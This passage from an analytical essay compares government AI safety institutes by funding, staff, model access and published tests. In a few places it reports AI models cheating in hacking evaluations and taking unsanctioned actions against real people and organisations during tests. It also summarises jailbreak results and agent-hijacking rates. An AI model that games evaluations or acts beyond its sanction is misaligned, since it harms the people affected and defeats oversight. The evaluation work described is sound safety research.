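| $27m | Formal request for the center, fiscal 2027 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| $28m | Total in the NIST presentation | 3.2 | 2.9 |
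| $55m | Minimum for all AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches the ratio of £66 million to $15 million, and Transformer itself gives the $15 million figure. The Associated Press's "about one-eighth" matches the ratio of $10 million to £60 million, the yearly average of £240 million over four years. This second calculation is a reconstruction, because the Associated Press does not show its working, and comparing the $11 million base with £66 million gives the same answer. The two estimates are compatible either way. Transformer included the loan and the Associated Press apparently did not, and they may also have used British figures from different years.

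The best ratio for fiscal 2026 would use the same twelve months for both countries. Half of the American fiscal year fell in the British year when UK AISI's budget was £66 million, and half in the year when it was £60 million. If UK AISI spent evenly through each year, its budget for those twelve months was £63 million, or $84.4 million. That is 8.4 times the center's appropriation, or 5.6 times its funding including the loan. Both ratios are reasonable, but anyone who cites one should say whether it includes the loan.

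The smallest ratios in the table are the least fair comparisons. The $27 million and $28 million figures are requests, so using them compares British plans with American requests. The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI work, including research and guidance produced outside the center. Comparing it with UK AISI alone makes the countries look almost equal because it counts a much broader range of American work than British work. A fair comparison would add British spending on AI standards and measurement, some of which belongs to other organizations, such as the Alan Turing Institute.

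Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff, a gap about half the size of the gap in money. This may be partly because UK AISI gives grants, which raise its budget without adding employees. The center may also get office space and administrative help from NIST that do not appear in its own budget.

### Rules for a fairer comparison

Statisticians have dealt with many of these problems when comparing how much countries spend on research. The OECD's Frascati Manual, first published in 1963 and last revised in 2015, contains the standard rules for measuring research and development spending and staff. Most of these rules would work for AI safety institutes with little change.

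It basically assigns spending to whoever performed the work, regardless of who paid for it. Each organization reports what it spent on its own research in a given year and lists money it passed to others separately. UK AISI would therefore have to separate its grants from the cost of its own laboratory. It says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants, but not over what period. If all £15 million came out of the £66 million for 2025/26, £51 million would remain for its own work, or 6.8 times the US center's $10 million. If the grants were spread evenly over three years, £61 million would remain, or 8.2 times. For either ratio to be fair, the center's grants would also have to be separated from its own spending.

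Grant programs also bring in outside money. The British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had more than £27 million for about 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft and others also provided support. A smaller program, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, had £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each. Adding these sums to UK AISI's budget would count company money as British public funding, and would probably count some public money twice.

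Double counting can also happen across countries when two governments pay into the same fund. Suppose a foreign institute gives £2 million to a grant program that UK AISI runs, and a university spends the money. The foreign institute reports the £2 million as spending, and UK AISI includes it in the size of its program, so anyone who adds up the two institutes' resources will count it twice. Under the manual's approach, only the university would report the £2 million as research performed, and the two institutes would report it as money passed on or received.

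Mistaking the period that a figure covers can cause an equally large error. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that UK AISI would receive £240 million. The article opened with a different sum "over the next three years", so a reader might assume that the £240 million also covered three years and calculate £80 million a year, 10.7 times the US center's appropriation. DSIT's later table shows that the £240 million covers four years.

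Budgets and spending can also change at different rates. Congress provided $51 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million that year. In fiscal 2026 Congress provided $56 million and NIST planned to commit $70 million, apparently because it had carried money over. The budget therefore grew by 10 percent, while commitments were set to grow by 83 percent. The Frascati approach would use actual spending, which is better evidence of the work an organization did but is available only after the year ends. A comparison of current institutes will usually have to rely on budgets and label them as plans.

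Converting currencies at the market rate ignores differences in prices. To compare research spending, the OECD uses purchasing power parities, exchange rates at which the same set of goods and services would cost the same in each country. These may correct too much or too little for an AI safety institute, whose costs are unusual. Cloud computing costs about the same in London and Washington, while salaries for the same engineer may differ considerably. If UK AISI spent half of its £66 million on staff and equally skilled people cost 25 percent less in Britain, its budget would buy as much as about $103 million would in the US, and the ratio to the center's $10 million would rise from 8.8 to 10.3. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that a reasonable adjustment for pay could change the result as much as the choice between £60 million and £66 million.

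### Counting people

Staff numbers avoid the problem of exchange rates, but they depend on whether posts or full-time equivalents (FTE) are counted. An FTE count measures working time, so two half-time employees equal one full-time employee. NIST's 34 new posts at the US center would amount to only 25 FTE in the first year, because NIST assumed that the posts would be vacant for a quarter of it. NIST's AI work as a whole had 81 posts but 67 FTE in fiscal 2025, and 93 posts but a planned 82 FTE in fiscal 2026.

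UK AISI's "100+ technical staff" may be a headcount or an FTE figure, so it shouldn't be compared directly with NIST's 82 FTE, even if both bodies did the same work. The UK figure also excludes policy, strategy and operations teams, whereas NIST's covers everyone in the program. The Frascati Manual calls for both a headcount and an FTE figure. The FTE figure includes only time spent on research, so an engineer who spends half the year on research and half briefing ministers would count as 0.5 FTE.

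"Technical" is hard to define. Of the 34 posts that NIST requested, 29 have scientific, engineering or information technology titles. The others are a program manager, an analyst and three people in administrative or technical support. But the 29 include three IT specialists, who might maintain computers rather than test models, and an "AI standards architect", who might write guidance. Excluding these four leaves 25 technical staff. Both totals are defensible, but the first is 16 percent higher than the second, even though they come from the same country's list. The manual divides staff into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff according to what they do, which would reveal such choices.

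Secondees, people who work at one organization while another employs them, are also hard to count. FedScoop quotes Kratsios as wanting the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and specialists from elsewhere in the American government already take part in some of its tests. If each organization counts only people on its own payroll, the center will look smaller than the team that runs its tests. If both organizations count secondees, they will be counted twice. The Frascati Manual has a separate category for people who contribute to an organization's research but aren't its employees. France could use the same category for engineers at LNE and Inria who work on tests for the national institute.

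High staff turnover would also make a headcount from a single date unreliable. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that people had left the center and that it had no permanent leader. A headcount from before the departures would overstate the staff available afterwards, while an annual average would partly hide the loss. Institutes would therefore do best to publish both the annual average and the number on a fixed day.

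The same budget can also pay for different numbers of staff. Less than a third of the $16 million increase that NIST requested would go on pay and benefits in the first year. The rest would include about $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services and $1.8 million for equipment. An institute that hires contractors to build its tests can have a large budget and a small staff without being inefficient, while another with the same budget might employ those people directly.

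### What better accounting would not fix

The Frascati Manual has one serious disadvantage for this purpose, which is that it covers research and development aimed at new knowledge and generally excludes routine testing. Inventing a way to measure whether a model can deceive its users would count as research and development, but running an established set of questions on a tenth model might not, although that is part of an AI safety institute's job. Writing advice for ministers probably would not count either. If institutes applied the manual strictly, one that spent its time testing new models quickly could appear to have fewer relevant staff than one that mainly did academic research. They would do better to borrow its rules for counting money and people but report testing, research, grants and policy work separately.

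The comparison depends on which organizations are included, and no accounting rule can settle that. In its October 2026 announcement, HM Treasury promised £165 million for work on AI and biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. With the extra £120 million for UK AISI, techUK put the total for AI security at more than £415 million, of which UK AISI's share was about 29 percent. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If another country gave some of these tasks to its AI safety institute, that institute would look much richer even if the two governments spent the same amount on the same work.

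Help that arrives without payment is equally hard to count. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That value presumably depends on the companies' own prices, and the credits cannot pay salaries. UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputers worth far more than its annual budget, but counting their full value would overstate its resources. The most accurate accounts would list such help in physical terms, such as hours of computing or amounts of model use, alongside the money.

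Resource counts also treat people with very different abilities as equal. Transformer describes the US center as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It names Paul Christiano as the center's head of AI safety. He formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, but a headcount gives him the same weight as a newly hired analyst.

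## The case for judging institutes by their access to models

An institute with ample money and skilled staff still cannot test a model its developer withholds. UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Yet in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, and a larger budget would not have changed that. People who judge institutes by access therefore ask which models an institute can test, how early it gets them and how much of each model it can use.

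The timing of access matters because tests run after release come too late to inform the developer's decision on whether to release the model. Limits on the number of requests to a public model may also leave too few results for reliable statistics, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

Companies mostly choose what to give institutes. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, warns that this exposes institutes to a "bait-and-switch", in which the models they test have little in common with the ones that companies build into products for billions of people. This mismatch could arise without deception. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release, so testers who start early may examine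 a version that nobody will use. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argues that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it. If so, an institute with perfect access to a model still could not judge some of the risks of the finished product.

### What deeper access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the main technical argument for deep access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can see the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set during training), and can train the model further. The paper adds a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

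Black-box testers have to guess which requests will reveal a problem, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, while a tester who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, a black-box tester may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. A tester who can train the model further can bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions could change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

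*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box testing. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists some advantages: the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any model, and testers who never see inside a system pose less of a risk to it. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a model is useful, so the disagreement is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It is mostly about when deeper access finds enough extra problems to justify the risk of a leak.

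Testers with deep access could work out parts of a company's design or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection. Another option is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can protect the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

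Comparisons between institutes also need care because papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat further training as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues class its ordinary form as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also class access to a model without refusal training as black-box, the shallowest of their three categories, because testers still see only what the model writes. UK AISI has asked developers for this kind of access since 2024, and it falls in that category even though it sounds deep. An institute could honestly describe the same arrangement in two ways, so it is safer to compare lists of what testers can do.

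The length of access is easier to compare than its depth, but companies seldom disclose it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. An institute with a month of black-box access might therefore learn more than one with three days of access to the model's internals.

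### What the agreements provide

The US center's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. In May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the center had by then renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta is not among the five companies, although *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

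The center's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives some of the terms. The center can test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement doesn't give the number of days before release or mention further training. It also omits whether the center may publish a result that a company dislikes and how either side can end an agreement. American officials did not disclose which models they had tested or what they had renegotiated, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, although OpenAI confirmed that it had provided GPT-5.5 before release.

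UK AISI also receives models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Microsoft announced such an agreement in May 2026, alongside its American one (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). The government is reluctant to say which other companies provide which models. In January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

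Westminster Brief records that a minister was more forthcoming in the House of Commons that May, describing UK AISI as one of the only laboratories in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models. "Engaged" could mean testing a model or meeting with a company. In 2024, a committee of MPs had found that the institute could not access some developers' models before release, and it asked the next government to name any companies that had refused access (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

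The EU AI Office has less confirmed access. In May 2026 OpenAI was sharing a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the office and with European businesses and governments, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. A model shared that widely may be meant for defending networks rather than for safety testing. The office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but The Decoder got no answer when it asked whether the office had access to Claude Mythos Preview.

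The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that UK AISI was the only government organization outside the US to receive that same model for safety testing. This is the clearest evidence on the institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. It means they had not received that model at the time, but companies may have given them others. Canada got access to OpenAI's "protocols" in April, but that term is too vague to show whether the access included a model.

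### The White House testing framework

Since August 2026 the US has had a second route to early access, and its terms are even harder to find. An executive order of 2 June gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set it up. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, they had to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers to find out whether their models qualify. Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

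A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the finished text was supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, computer security and protecting companies' intellectual property (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials reviewed it with the industry on 4 August. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models, which anyone can download.

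Even the outcome of that meeting is uncertain. Fortune reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both reports can be true if the companies agreed informally. The administration planned to give the details only to participating companies, which Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said would leave American allies guessing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the text as of 10 September. A month later, Stan's report on British access did not mention publication either.

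The framework makes it harder to compare the US center with other institutes, because another US agency can have access that the center lacks. The order gave the main roles to other agencies. If a developer hands a model to the NSA, the country gains access, but the center's engineers may never see it. The exclusion of open models matters less for this comparison, because every institute can download them and examine their weights.

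### Who received which models in 2026

Governments had unequal access to Anthropic's most powerful models in 2026. In April UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, while the European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned how the model worked from conversations with Anthropic but could not test it, The Decoder reports. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable, a more widely available model, before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

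By then, the American government had shown that it could cut off such access. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", wherever they were, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That wording covers foreign government testers as well as ordinary customers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and the order also affected the NSA, which was using Mythos (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

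The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised closer cooperation. GovCon Wire reports that the company's commitments included wider pre-release access for American government testers, with help from its technical staff. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Cyber Security News, 2026). The US government can therefore also end UK AISI's access, whatever the institute's agreement with Anthropic says about ending it.

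The clearest case of unequal treatment was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations had received the model but UK AISI had not (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that no organization outside the US had the model. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

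Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official gave "they're American companies" as the reason and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The early British test of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy if American testers had gone first.

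It is less clear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request. Anthropic had not explained the decision when the Financial Times reported it, but when announcing the model the company said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (Enikos, *ΗΠΑ*). The White House probably played a part, but Anthropic might not have shared the model even without its involvement.

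On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI would keep its early access after all. The only model he named as under test was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which the reported White House request did not cover. His announcement therefore doesn't show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" about future access but would not promise that it was permanent, because Britain was relying on "someone else's technology". An earlier agreement between the British and American institutes to share access to models (AI Safety Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*) evidently did not prevent the request.

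### A scale of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine depth of access with the information a developer provides. The scale below has more levels and separates released models from unreleased ones, which helps when comparing institutes. It also adds legal guarantees at the top.

| Level | What the institute can use |
|---|---|
| 1. Public | A released model with its usual safeguards, on the same terms as any customer |
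| 2. Special | A released or restricted model on terms that ordinary customers do not get |
| 3. Early | An unreleased model with its safeguards on; testers see only its answers |
| 4. Early, fewer safeguards | An unreleased model with safeguards reduced or removed |
| 5. Early and deep | Level 4 for at least 20 business days, with further training, internal data and the developer's own test results |
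| 6. Guaranteed | Level 5 as a legal right, which neither the developer nor another government can withdraw |

An institute can also have less than the first level of access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so UK AISI could not use it even as a customer.

The next table shows the highest level of access that public evidence supports for each of four bodies. "Unclear" means that the statements described above do not settle the point, though other documents might.

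| Body | Highest level with evidence | Classified testing | Rights to publish and to end agreements | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | 4 | Yes | Unclear | Days before release; further training; internal data |
| UK AISI | 3, probably 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Which developers supply versions without safeguards |
| EU AI Office | 2 | Unclear | Unclear | Whether it tests the models it receives |
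| Canada | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | Whether OpenAI's "protocols" included a model |

The US center's placement relies on two statements from NIST, that the center tests unreleased models and that developers frequently reduce the safeguards. NIST does not say that any of the unreleased models had reduced safeguards, but it would be odd if none did. UK AISI may well belong on the same level, since it asked for versions without safeguards in 2024 and has tested many unreleased models since. The two are one level apart mostly because of what they have announced.

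The EU AI Office does not fit the order of the scale. Its legal power to obtain models would put it near the top, but its confirmed access puts it near the bottom. In the spring of 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that once the office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got Mythos if it needed to (IAPP). In September a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA's access raises the EU's standing but not the AI Office's, just as the NSA's access does not raise the US center's.

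### Why counting agreements misleads

Counting signed agreements would be much simpler, but the count can rise without any new testing. The US center's count rose from two to five when it announced new agreements in May 2026, but the more than 40 evaluations it reported that day were already complete.

Agreements can also differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. One might give an institute a month's access to a model without safeguards, while another might only commit the two sides to talking before a launch. Most of the texts are secret, so anyone counting the agreements has to treat them as equal. A British total would be hard to produce, because the government refers to agreements with "major" developers and declines to list which models it receives.

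An access agreement is also a poor guide to what an institute receives. De Zoete wrote that UK AISI had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers, but acknowledged in the same letter that it had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had decided by 1 June to let the EU's ENISA use Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but ENISA began testing only in September. During those three months, a list of access agreements would have included a model that the agency was not testing.

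A record of individual models is more informative. For UK AISI in 2026, officials have confirmed early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, and no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September. The reports describe a request to withhold new models, but they don't establish whether the institute ever received these three. Narayan confirmed that the institute tested Gemini 4 Argon, but not that testing began before release. The record has gaps, but it separates refusals from missing information, and anyone can correct it when more becomes public.

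### Does access measure the institute or its location?

Critics of this measure can point out that UK AISI was no less skilled when Mythos 5.1 was released than when it tested GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier. Its access changed because of decisions by the US government or a company in California. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" but said UK AISI had more overall capacity than the US center. If he is right, ranking the institutes by access to that model puts the less capable one first.

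However, location cannot explain everything. Canada, Japan and Germany are also American allies, but in April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to UK AISI rather than to any of them. The most likely reasons include the institute's record of competent testing and its working relationships with companies. Political closeness probably helped too, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each reason counted. Skill can also bring deeper access over time, because developers have more reason to trust an institute that protects their secrets and finds faults they have missed.

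Some commentators on the Mythos 5.1 case drew practical conclusions about UK AISI's future. The Next Web quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two more years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants governments to make testing mandatory. But a British law could not easily force an American company to hand over a model it does not sell in Britain, particularly if the American government had told the company not to.

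Access is best understood as a condition for using capacity, but losing it for a long time can also reduce capacity. Testers who no longer see the newest models cannot find out whether their methods still work on them, and the best engineers may leave for an institute or company that has access. A short interruption like the one in September is therefore weak evidence about an institute's skill, but several years without early access would be good reason to doubt that it could still test a frontier model well.

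Open models allow a partial check on skill, because every institute can download the same weights and train the model further without permission. If an institute with little early access finds faults in an open model that better-connected testers missed, its low place on the access scale probably reflects its connections more than its ability. Work on open models doesn't test how well an institute handles the secrecy and short deadlines of testing before release, and a small institute may lack the computers to run the largest models.

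## The case for judging institutes by their published tests

A published test is the most direct evidence of an institute's capacity that outsiders can examine. A sound one shows that the institute has done good work, whereas money and early access only make such work possible. Other experts can look for mistakes in the method and sometimes repeat the test.

Publication is also useful in itself. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let the US center publish its research as far as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and let businesses avoid models with known security weaknesses. The UK government gave similar reasons for publishing UK AISI's results in December 2025, but it also wanted to give the public "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI. Governments therefore publish tests partly to promote themselves,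 and they can choose which ones to publish.

### The British record

The broadest British publication is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems between November 2023 and late 2025. It covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to do long tasks unaided, loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society. The methods range from automatically graded questions to studies of people using the models. Each model attempted each task ten times unless a chart gives a different number.

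In one study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the model group did, not 94 percent.

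The institute also tried to get past the safeguards of two systems released six months apart. Its experts defeated the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but they needed more than seven hours to defeat the second and had to invent a new technique. They eventually found a technique that worked across many kinds of harmful request for every system they tested.

Outsiders can check the reasoning behind these results more easily than the results themselves. AISI mostly combined results from many models and withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute described its evaluations as "reproducible" that month, but outsiders can reproduce only those with public tasks.

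The institute's 2026 tests of named models are easier to inspect. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, and succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. Where a table might record only "failed", the AI Security Institute explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

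AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, covers a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Because the institute published the number of attempts, readers can judge how strongly the improvement from three to six suggests that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three about 37 percent of the time. The result on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence on its own. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, strengthens the case.

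In the same post, the institute estimated how quickly models were getting better at hacking. It defined the length of each small task by how long a human expert would need, then calculated the length of task that a model could complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated that the length was doubling every eight months.

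AISI also published several reasons to be cautious about this estimate. It had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the set could no longer measure those models well. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and data from METR, a research non-profit, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. These details make the result more useful than a bare claim of rapid progress, and an institute that can describe the faults of its own test probably understands the test.

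UK AISI has published other work on the weaknesses of its tests. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its tests. The quality of a test therefore also depends on how well the testers contain the model.

The number of publications is a poor guide to how much testing UK AISI does. AISI put 41 posts on its blog between 2 February and 26 October 2026, but only five mainly report how named models performed in a test. One of the five, from September, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The total rises to about 20 if it includes studies that ran models to answer a general question, such as whether a larger computing allowance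 changes their scores. Most of the other posts announce software tools, partnerships or grants, or discuss policy and methods. The total depends far more on which kinds of post are included than on any likely counting error.

### The American record

In May 2026 the US center claimed to have completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of unreleased models, but it did not define "evaluation". NIST's previous sentence listed testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", and "such" could cover all three.

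The government also withdrew the announcement containing this figure. White House officials told the center to remove it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. A press-release service still carries the text. Governments can remove what they have published, so anyone comparing publications over time should keep copies.

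The September 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a better guide to the center's work than the total. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the center compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI, as the center was then called, concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.

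BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of malicious requests in tests of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent. R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that took control of an AI agent. This ratio is useful only with the underlying rates, because 6 percent is twelve times 0.5 percent and 60 percent is twelve times 5 percent, but the second difference would be much more worrying.

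The DeepSeek assessment and UK AISI's trends report had partly different purposes. The center compared national industries and looked at cost and popularity as well as security. UK AISI wrote that it did not intend its report to compare specific models or developers. It would therefore be unfair to both institutes to compare the documents as if each were the institute's best attempt at the same task.

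The center later assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST called the model only a modest improvement on one of the DeepSeek models. In May 2026 the center published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Budd cited in his letter as an example of the center's public work.

In July, CAISI (2026) reported on another assessment, this time done with UK AISI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The two institutes called the results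 preliminary and noted that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone but had used more tasks for other models.

All four assessments cover Chinese models. The center and UK AISI had published joint results for OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, but the later assessments give outsiders little evidence about the center's work on unreleased American models, where its access is most unusual. The later assessments are better evidence of its technical skill on models that any well-equipped institute could test.

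### Guides, tools and funded papers

Other institutes often publish work other than model tests, such as Japan's guidelines, Singapore's Project Moonshot toolkit and the EU AI Office's codes of practice, which tell companies how to meet their legal duties. These are only examples, so they don't show that these three bodies, or the institutes in Canada and South Korea, have never published a model test. A complete count would need a search in several languages.

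Each kind of publication needs its own standard. A guide is useful if its advice is sound and testers follow it. A toolkit is evidence of engineering skill, and its value depends on whether other people can use it to produce reliable results. For example, people outside UK AISI use its Inspect toolkit to run tests that the institute never sees.

Papers that an institute funds but doesn't write are the easiest to miss. If Canada's institute pays for a university study, the paper will probably appear under the researchers' names and on the university's website. A search of only the institute's site will miss it, and crediting it to both organisations would count it twice. The paper is also better evidence of the institute's ability to choose good projects than of its staff's ability to do the research.

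Official publication lists mix tests with other kinds of work. NIST has put model assessments on the same news list as draft guidance for developers and a new testing environment for researchers. Counting entries would treat a test of DeepSeek and an announcement about future research as equal amounts of work.

### Why the totals do not compare

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. The US center reported more than 40 evaluations five months later. The US figure could represent much less work, because testing one model can involve several evaluations.

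An invented example shows how much the unit matters. In one month, an institute receives three successive versions of the same unreleased model. It tests each version in four areas: hacking, biology, the ability to act unaided and the strength of its safeguards. Each area has 50 tasks, and each version attempts each task ten times.

| What counts as one evaluation | Calculation | Total for the month |
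|---|---|---|
| A model | 1 | 1 |
| A risk area | 4 | 4 |
| One version in one risk area | 3 × 4 | 12 |
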